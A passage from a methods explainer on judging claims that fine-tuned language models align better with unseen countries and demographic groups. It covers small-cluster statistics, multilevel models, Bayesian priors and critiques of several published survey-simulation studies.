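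Canay and colleagues also assume that the true effect is the same in every group, but they treat the groups as fixed, so chance variation comes only from sampling within them. The company's gains differ between countries, and it wants to make a claim about unseen groups. It therefore assumes instead that it drew its countries at random and that their true gains are spread symmetrically around μ. Differences between countries are then part of the variation that the sign flips represent. If the company picked its countries for convenience, this justification doesn't apply.

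Coin tosses produce only 2^K different datasets, so the bootstrap has the same minimum p-value as the sign-flip test in the simple case. Matthew Webb proposed replacing the coin with a six-sided die, which selects one of six values to multiply each group's residuals by. Five countries then have 7,776 combinations instead of 32. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the die works almost as well as the coin for most numbers of groups and sometimes much better for very small ones. Canay and colleagues point out that their proof does not cover the six-valued weights. Simulations therefore support a p-value of 0.01 from five countries with these weights, but the symmetry argument does not.

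The method also usually finds too few effects when only a few countries have the feature of interest, such as a local office, and it may find almost none when only one does. It can fail even with many groups if a few extreme ones dominate the total. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that adding more groups does not fix the coin-toss version when the data are so heavy-tailed that the usual bell-curve approximation no longer holds.

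An ordinary bootstrap, which redraws whole countries at random, is a poor substitute. With five countries, it, like the basic cluster-robust method, both gives a spread that is 11% too small and makes no allowance for having estimated s from five numbers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for AI tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's free program, *evalstats*, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The simulations behind this advice concern test items, but a company that entered one average per country would have the same kind of data.

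### Multilevel models

A multilevel model estimates the average (μ), the variation between groups (τ) and the variation within groups (σ) in a single regression. It can also include characteristics of people and countries. The mixed models that NIST recommends belong to the same family.

Its estimate for a single country combines that country's data with the overall average. The share of weight on the country's own data is

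τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Suppose the average score is 70, τ is 5 and σ is 40, and one country scores 60. If 50 people took part there, the country's own data get 44% of the weight and the model estimates its true score at 65.6. With 1,000 people, the data get 94% of the weight and the estimate is 60.6. Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage. It makes estimates for individual countries more accurate on average, because an extreme score from a small sample is often partly luck. But if a country with a small sample really is unusual, the estimate will make it look more ordinary than it is.

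Shrinkage depends on the estimate of τ, which is very uncertain with few groups. If τ is estimated as zero, the model gives every country the same score, however different the countries are. For a country with no data, the estimated score is μ, or a prediction from the country's characteristics if the model includes any.

### The dispute over how many countries multilevel models need

In 2013, the political scientist Daniel Stegmueller published simulations of multilevel models with different numbers of countries. With fewer than about 20 countries, the usual method, maximum likelihood, seemed to give biased estimates of the effects of country characteristics. Its 95% intervals also contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Stegmueller recommended Bayesian methods instead.

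Elff and colleagues replied that the bias wasn't real. Mathematicians had long known that maximum likelihood gives unbiased coefficients in linear multilevel models under fairly general conditions, whatever the number of groups. In models for yes-or-no answers, having few people in each group can cause bias, but national surveys rarely have that problem.

They traced the apparent bias to the simulations. Stegmueller had run 1,000 simulated studies for each number of countries, too few to rule out chance, and had started each set of simulations from the same random seed, 12345. The sets therefore shared much of their random variation, which made a chance error look like a pattern. The bias shrank with 10,000 simulated studies, and the pattern disappeared when each set had a different seed.

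The overconfidence was real, but Elff and colleagues could correct its two causes. First, maximum likelihood underestimates the variation between groups, for much the same reason that basic cluster-robust errors are too small. Restricted maximum likelihood, an option in most software, largely removes this error. Second, the software used a normal distribution where it should have used a t distribution. Elff and colleagues recommend a t distribution with K − l − 1 degrees of freedom, where l is the number of country characteristics in the model.

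| Estimation method | Distribution used for intervals | Lowest coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Bell curve | 77% |
| Restricted maximum likelihood | Bell curve | 86% |
| Maximum likelihood | t | 91% |
| Restricted maximum likelihood | t | About 95% |

With both corrections, the intervals were accurate even with five countries. An ordinary regression on five country averages would give almost the same four percentages, which suggests that the multilevel model made much the same calculation.

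The corrections can change conclusions. Stegmueller reanalysed a study of support for the European Union among 10,777 people in 14 countries. With maximum likelihood, trade balance and inflation had clear effects, but the Bayesian intervals for both included zero. The model has four country characteristics, so Elff and colleagues used 14 − 4 − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom. Their corrected intervals were almost identical to the Bayesian ones.

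Judging by these simulations, Elff and colleagues have the stronger argument about bias, and their corrections remove the main reason to avoid maximum likelihood. They acknowledge that the simulations were simpler than most real data. Stegmueller was still right to distrust the standard output, because the widely used programs Stata and Mplus default to maximum likelihood and the bell curve. Elff and colleagues suspect that many published studies are overconfident as a result.

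Their reply also changes how to interpret some recommended minimums. Bryan and Jenkins advised using at least 25 countries for linear models and 30 for models of yes-or-no outcomes. Their simulations also relied on the normal distribution, so part of the problem they found has a simple correction. But an accurate interval can still be too wide to be useful. With five countries and one country characteristic, the analyst has three degrees of freedom and must multiply the standard error by 3.18. With three characteristics, the analyst has only one degree of freedom and the multiplier rises to 12.7.

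### How the prior on τ affects Bayesian results

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. With thousands of people per country, the prior on σ hardly affects the result, but the prior on τ can affect it a great deal because τ must be estimated from only five countries.

The table shows results for the company's five gains under different priors on τ. The calculations ignore noise within countries and assume no prior knowledge of the average. The last column shows what the results would be for thirty countries with the same average and standard deviation.

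| Prior on τ | 95% interval, 5 countries | 95% interval, 30 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on the logarithm of τ | 2.0 to 6.0 | 3.4 to 4.6 |
| Flat on τ | 1.4 to 6.6 | 3.4 to 4.6 |
| Flat on τ² | −0.3 to 8.3 | 3.4 to 4.6 |
| Worth ten earlier countries with a spread of 1 point | 2.9 to 5.1 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Worth ten earlier countries with a spread of 5 points | −0.1 to 8.1 | 2.9 to 5.1 |

An analyst could describe any of the three flat priors as neutral. With five countries, the first gives the same interval as the t test, while the third leaves it uncertain whether the method helps. With thirty countries, all three agree to one decimal place.

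The last two priors contain real information, which helps if the information is good, since earlier studies of similar methods can partly make up for a small K. But these priors still give noticeably different intervals with thirty countries. A company that uses Bayesian methods with few groups should choose its prior before seeing the results, explain where the prior came from, and publish the results under at least one alternative. Otherwise readers can't tell how much of the conclusion comes from the country data rather than the prior.

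### When every group answers the same questions

Most alignment studies put the same questions to every group. Some questions favour the new method more than others, and a question may favour it in one country but not in another. Let ω (omega) be the standard deviation of the true gain between questions, and let λ (lambda) measure how much a question's gain varies from country to country after allowing for the country's and the question's own averages. With K countries and Q questions, and enough people to make sampling noise negligible,

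variance of the average gain = τ²/K + ω²/Q + λ²/(KQ)

Suppose the company asks people in 30 countries 20 questions, with τ = 2, ω = 6 and λ = 5. The three terms are 0.13, 1.80 and 0.04, so the standard error is 1.4 points. Doubling the number of countries would barely reduce it, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it to 1.0.

The right analysis depends on whether the claim extends to new countries, new questions or both. A t test on the 30 country averages gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. This standard error is correct for a claim about the same 20 questions in new countries, because every country answered all 20 and the differences between questions don't affect the comparison. For a claim about new questions in the same 30 countries, the company would instead average each question over the countries and run a t test on the 20 question averages, which gives a standard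 error of about 1.4 points.

A claim about new questions in new countries must allow for both sources of variation. Two-way clustering calculates the variance with countries as the clusters, adds the variance with questions as the clusters, and subtracts the part that both include. In this example, that is 0.18 + 1.84 − 0.04, or about 1.98, the same total as before. With real data, the subtraction can produce a negative variance. MacKinnon and colleagues note that omitting the subtraction avoids this problem and is valid in large samples under some assumptions. Clark's 1973 test for words and people also adds the two variances without subtracting anything. This counts the shared part twice, which helps explain why Forster and Dickinson found such tests too cautious when words hardly differed.

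A multilevel model can include separate terms for countries and questions. The K − l − 1 rule doesn't apply to this design, so Elff and colleagues strongly recommend the Satterthwaite or Kenward–Roger method, which estimates the degrees of freedom from the data. In the example above, most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 questions, so either method would give close to 20 degrees of freedom, however many countries the company added.

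### Matching the method to the number of groups

These ranges are approximate and assume independent groups of similar size. MacKinnon and colleagues advise particular caution with 12 groups or fewer, or when a few groups dominate the data.

| Groups (K) | Suitable analysis | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | Publish every group's result; add a t test on the K numbers if a bell curve is plausible | Sign flips can't reach 0.05, and Bayesian results depend heavily on the prior for τ |
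| 6 to 12 | A t test on the K numbers, checked with a sign-flip test | With six groups, a sign-flip test reaches 0.05 only if all six agree; there is little room for group characteristics |
| 13 to 29 | The same, or a multilevel model with restricted maximum likelihood and a t distribution; for other regressions, jackknife errors or the wild cluster bootstrap | Default software settings give intervals that are too narrow |
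| 30 or more | Any of these methods, with results recalculated without each group in turn | One very large group, or very few groups with the feature of interest, can still make the results unreliable |
| Any number, with a claim that also covers new questions | Two-way clustering, or a multilevel model with terms for groups and questions | Too few questions limit precision as much as too few groups |

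## Judging published claims about unseen groups

Readers of a published study can usually work out how far its conclusion extends, even without the raw data. They need to know which groups were unseen, how many there were, how the researchers chose them and what the error bars cover. Four studies that tested language models on unseen groups differ on all of these points.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduces GPO, a method to predict a group's answers to survey questions from its answers to other questions. GPO attaches a small network to a language model and trains the network on several groups. The network then uses a new group's answers to 15 or 20 questions to predict the rest. GPO's alignment scores were on average 7.1% higher than those of the best rival method for American demographic groups, and 8.4% higher for countries.

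Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned (further trained) four open models on SubPOP, a dataset of answers to 3,229 poll questions from the same 22 American groups that GPO used. The tuned model receives only a group's name and a question, and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. Even a perfect model would have a small error against the poll results, because polls sample a limited number of people. Suh and colleagues therefore measured the share of the untuned model's error above this minimum that fine-tuning removed.

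Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with countries in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They tuned seven open models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries and tested them on other countries.

The most recent of the four, *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examines when it helps to tell a model who is judging whether a post is offensive. Its test on unseen groups is a short check in an appendix. It uses D3CODE, a collection of offensiveness ratings by people in 21 countries.

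| Method or data | Unseen groups | How the researchers chose them | What the error bars cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | About 13, 9 or 4 American groups; about 8, 6 or 3 countries | Splits of an existing list of 22 groups, and of 14 countries picked to span the continents | Three splits and three random seeds |
| SubPOP | 23 American groups | Categories in the same polls that the training data left out | Differences between groups |
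| World Values Survey | 17 countries | All the African countries surveyed, plus medium-income countries from each continent | No error bars |
| D3CODE | 5 groups | One for each of five characteristics | No error bars |

### Counting the unseen groups

The total that a paper gives most prominently often includes groups used for training, as do GPO's 22 American groups and 14 countries. Zhao, Dang and Grover trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of these groups, so the largest training set left only about four American groups or three countries for testing. Even if GPO had improved results for all three countries, it could still fail to do so for up to 63% of similar countries.

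Zhao, Dang and Grover report that GPO did better when it trained on more groups. With one of their two language models, the alignment score for American groups rose from 0.920 to 0.926 and then 0.946 as the training share grew. But the test groups changed at the same time, and the four groups in the last test may have been easier to predict. The scores for countries, 0.798, 0.820 and 0.799, did not rise steadily. A fairer test would keep the same test groups and vary only the number of training groups.

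The same paper contains a much larger test in which each "group" is one person. The researchers picked 100 participants at random from each of 15 polls, trained on 40% of them and tested on the other 60%, about 900 people in all. GPO did better than the methods it was compared with on all 15 topics. This is good evidence that GPO works for new American poll participants, but the test doesn't include any additional countries.

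Cao and colleagues use two test sets, one of 8 African countries and one of 11 medium-income countries. Nigeria and Morocco are in both, so K is 17 rather than 19.

For D3CODE, the unseen groups were Oceania, Brazil, people aged 50 or over, people whose gender was recorded as "Other", and the eighth of ten levels of socioeconomic status. Counting these as K = 5 would be right only if a continent, a country and a socioeconomic level could all be drawn from the same population of groups. Brazil is the only country among them, so K is 1 for a claim about unseen countries, and no prediction interval can be calculated.

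SubPOP has a milder version of this problem. Most of its 23 unseen groups belong to characteristics that the training data already covered. For example, SubPOP trained its model on the top and bottom income brackets and tested it on two in between. Age is the only characteristic missing from training. Tuning closed 44.7% of the gap on average for the four age groups, about as much as for the other unseen groups. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one new characteristic.

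Two other studies left one language at a time out of training and then tested the model on it. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) did this for hate-speech detection in three clusters covering ten languages. Most of the gains from training on a cluster changed by no more than one point when the tested language was missing from the training data. But joint training had already helped in these clusters, so the result may not extend to a language that has no such cluster. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) also found only a small average loss, but the models did clearly worse in Haryanvi and Gujarati when those languages were left out. If the researchers had tested only two or three languages, they could easily have missed both.

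### Unseen groups with familiar members

SubPOP's training groups include men and women, who together made up 98.9% of respondents in one of the polls. Almost everyone in an unseen group such as Catholics or under-30s therefore also belongs to a group the model trained on. Other unseen groups are close to a training group, as "very conservative" is to "conservative".

Tuning helped least for two groups that are harder to infer from the others, closing 27.5% of the gap for people whose race was recorded as "Other" and 29.8% for Orthodox Christians. Suh and colleagues suspect the first group is too mixed for a model to infer its opinions from those of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans.

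A test on new groups may still use familiar questions. In GPO's tests, every group answered the same survey, so the network had already learned how the training groups answered the questions on which it was scored. The paper's list of rival methods omits an obvious comparison, which is to predict the training groups' average answer for every new group. GPO's lead over its closest rival is fair, because that method trained on the same groups. SubPOP's test is harder in this respect because it used new questions as well as new groups.

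Countries can be similar even though they share no members. Nine of GPO's 14 countries have a close neighbour on the list, such as Canada and the United States or Brazil and Argentina. A random split will often put one country of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set.

Cao and colleagues set a stricter test by leaving all African countries out of training. But four of the eight African test countries (Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia) are Arabic-speaking, as are Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon in the training set. The best evidence about countries unlike those in training therefore comes from the other four: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. In the second test set, Czechia and New Zealand closely resemble two training countries, Slovakia and Australia.

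### What the error bars cover

GPO's standard deviations are small, between 0.003 and 0.013 for the American scores above. They measure how much the average over the test groups changed between random seeds. If the three seeds used the same test groups, as the paper's description suggests, these figures include no variation between groups. The figures that combine the three splits include some, but three splits of one short list are far from three independent samples. The paper reports averages rather than each group's gain, so readers can't calculate how much the gain varied between groups.

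Suh and colleagues do publish every group's result, which makes a proper calculation possible.

| | Seen groups | Unseen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 22 | 23 |
| Average share of the gap closed | 46.7% | 43.1% |
| Standard deviation between groups | 4.4 points | 6.7 points |
| 95% interval for the average | 45% to 49% | 40% to 46% |
| 95% prediction interval for one more group | 37% to 56% | 29% to 57% |

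The model did slightly worse on groups it hadn't trained on, by 3.6 points with a rough interval of 0.2 to 7.0. But all 23 improved, and a new group would have to fall more than six standard deviations below the average improvement to gain nothing, a margin that few published results have.

The shared membership weakens this evidence but does not overturn it. Groups that share members tend to have similar gains, so the spread among them understates the spread among separate groups. If the gains of any two groups had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard deviation would be 6.7/√(1 − 0.5), or about 9.5 points, and the average would also be less certain. The prediction interval for a new group that shared no members with the tested ones would run from about 19% to 67%, still well above zero.

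That interval applies only to other American groups of the kind that pollsters record, and it comes from one of the four models, Llama-2-7B. Suh and colleagues ask when the model might fail on unseen groups, and note that they have not tested combinations of characteristics, such as young Orthodox women. When they varied the amount of training data, a random quarter of it gave 72% to 78% of the total improvement. They drew that quarter from all 22 groups, so we can't tell from this test whether training on fewer groups would have been enough.

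Cao and colleagues report averages over their test countries without a margin of error or the spread between countries. Their charts show that results varied. On familiar questions, the model's top answer matched the majority's nearly 80% of the time in Ethiopia and Nigeria. It did much worse on new questions, particularly in Egypt and Tunisia.

*ACE-Align* (2026), a later study, suggests that the gains may be uneven. It applied Cao and colleagues' method to 14 countries and raised the average alignment score from 81.2 to 84.5 out of 100. Ethiopia, which started near the bottom, gained 8.7 points, while Japan gained 1.6. Seventeen countries would be enough for a useful prediction interval if researchers published the gain for each one.

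### How much of the gain depends on the group

A model can improve for an unseen country just by learning how people in general answer surveys, or by no longer putting nearly all its weight on one option, even if it learns nothing about countries. Cao and colleagues checked for this with a control that other researchers could easily copy. They replaced the country name in each test prompt with a randomly chosen one and compared the predictions with the original country's answers.

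The results below are for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The score measures how similar the predicted and real distributions of answers are, and 1 is a perfect match.

| | African countries, familiar questions | African countries, new questions | Medium-income countries, familiar questions | Medium-income countries, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, true name | 0.650 | 0.589 | 0.657 | 0.584 |
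| Tuned, random name | 0.826 | 0.751 | 0.833 | 0.764 |
| Tuned, true name | 0.881 | 0.783 | 0.890 | 0.784 |
| Share of the gain that needs the true name | 24% | 16% | 24% | 10% |

For African countries and familiar questions, tuning raised the score by 0.231, and 0.176 of that remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The other 0.055, about a quarter of the gain, depended on naming the right country. Averaged over all the tests, naming the right country added between 0.015 and 0.037 to each of the seven models' scores.

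The split is approximate because some random names will belong to similar countries, which inflates the general share, and others may mislead the model, which lowers it. A third prompt that named no country would help separate these effects.

The general part of the gain is still useful to someone who wants a forecast for Kenya. But a claim that the model has learned to adapt to unseen cultures rests on the 0.055 gained by naming the right country, which is small next to other effects in the same study. Shuffling the order of the answer options lowered the score for African countries from 0.881 to 0.820. Cao and colleagues rightly call that drop small compared with the effect of tuning, but it is slightly larger than the 0.055.

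Another baseline, which predicts the average answers of the training countries, looks oddly low. It scored only 0.51 for African countries on familiar questions, while a tuned model given a random country name scored 0.826, even though it has little information beyond those averages. Anyone who relies on a comparison with this baseline should recalculate the baseline first.

Suh and colleagues checked the same thing differently, by giving the model one education level in the prompt and comparing its prediction with the answers of people at another. In the real polls, people with similar levels of education give more similar answers. The untuned model did not reproduce this pattern, but the tuned model did, although it had trained on only two of the six levels. This is good evidence that the tuned model uses the group's name, but they don't divide the 43.1% into a general part and a specific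 one.

The D3CODE test needs a comparison with a model that ignores demographics, but lacks one. On individual ratings, the model's balanced accuracy was 0.546 for people in seen groups and 0.556 for those in unseen groups, where guessing would give 0.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method can generalise to unseen groups, but a model that ignored demographics would also do about equally well for both. The researchers had trained a version without demographic information, and testing it on the same five groups would have shown whether the group descriptions helped there. In their main results, demographic information did not help trained models predict individuals' ratings, though it did help them estimate what share of people would find a post offensive.

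On those estimated shares, the average squared error was higher for the unseen groups than for the rest, at 0.310 versus 0.255 when the researchers looked at each group separately, and 0.122 versus 0.070 when they pooled all raters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Part of it may be noise, because the five unseen groups probably supplied fewer raters than the rest. With one model and no error bars, readers can't tell how much of the gap is noise.

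Like Eriksson and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that all their models' predictions, tuned or not, differed less between countries than real answers do. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on language models, even tuned ones, to simulate survey results. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on cultural data brought them closer to human values on average but consistently made their behaviour less diverse.

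### New countries and new questions

Cao and colleagues report that new questions were harder for their models than new countries. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score for unseen African countries fell from 0.881 on familiar questions to 0.783 on new ones. On those new questions, the model scored 0.777 for the 46 countries it was trained on, so it did no worse for countries it had never seen.

The control suggests that the model lost little accuracy on new countries because it had learned little about any one country that helped with new questions. On new questions, naming the right country added only 0.021, even for the 46 training countries. The small loss therefore may not mean that the model transfers very well to new countries.

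The pattern holds for the four Llama and Vicuna models, but for the three models based on Qwen, the same score was higher on new questions in five of six comparisons.

New questions are harder to predict the more they differ from the training questions. Cao and colleagues trained on topics such as social values, trust and migration, then tested on politics. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, instead split American poll questions into training and test sets that covered the same broad range of topics. A small tuned model was almost as accurate on the test questions as on the training questions, with average distances from the real answers of 0.13 and 0.12. Transfer between topics depended on how closely they were related. Questions therefore need the same scrutiny as countries, because a test is easier when its material closely resembles the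 training material.

Some studies hold out questions but no groups. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) trained on 100,000 answers from 12 countries and tested on different questions in the same countries. This is a sensible test of transfer to new topics, but it provides no evidence about other countries.

### What each study can claim

| Method or data | A claim the results support |
|---|---|
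| GPO | Given 15 or 20 answers from an American demographic group like these, GPO predicts the group's answers to familiar questions better than the rival methods tested. For countries, the results describe only those in the test. |
| SubPOP | For another American group of the kind that pollsters record, tuning will probably close between 29% and 57% of the gap. |
| World Values Survey | Tuning improved the average prediction in two sets of unseen countries, mostly by teaching the models how people in general answer. |
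| D3CODE | One model judged individual ratings about equally well in five unseen groups and in seen ones, but estimated shares less accurately. |

### What to report in a new study

Most of the uncertainty about these four studies comes from missing details that their authors could have added in a few lines. A study that makes a claim about unseen groups should:

- Name the population of groups that the claim covers, and say whether the claim extends to new questions.
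- Give K beside the number of people and questions, with a separate count for each kind of group.
- Explain how the groups were chosen, from what list, and which ones dropped out or refused.
- State what each unseen group supplied before the test, whether nothing, a name or a number of answers.
- Disclose any members, close relatives or questions that the test groups share with the training data.
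- Publish each group's result under both the old method and the new one.
- Report the standard deviation between groups, an interval for the average and a prediction interval, and keep all three apart from variation between random seeds.
- Include a run with the wrong group names, and another that predicts the training groups' average answer.
- Say how many versions of the method the researchers tried, and which groups they used to choose between them.

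The wording of the conclusion should then match the evidence. For the chatbot company, with invented figures, three honest versions would be:

| Claim | Evidence | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 countries drawn at random, all of which gained | "Scores rose by 8 points on average (95% interval 7.2 to 8.8); another country will probably gain between 2 and 14 points, and we are 95% confident that at least 95% of countries would gain." |
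| Moderate | 15 countries drawn at random, with mixed results | "Scores rose by 4 points on average (95% interval 1.8 to 6.2), but another country could gain as much as 13 points or lose as much as 5." |
| Weak | Five countries where the company had partners | "Scores rose by 2 to 6 points in the five countries we tested, which we chose for convenience, and we don't know whether they would rise elsewhere." |
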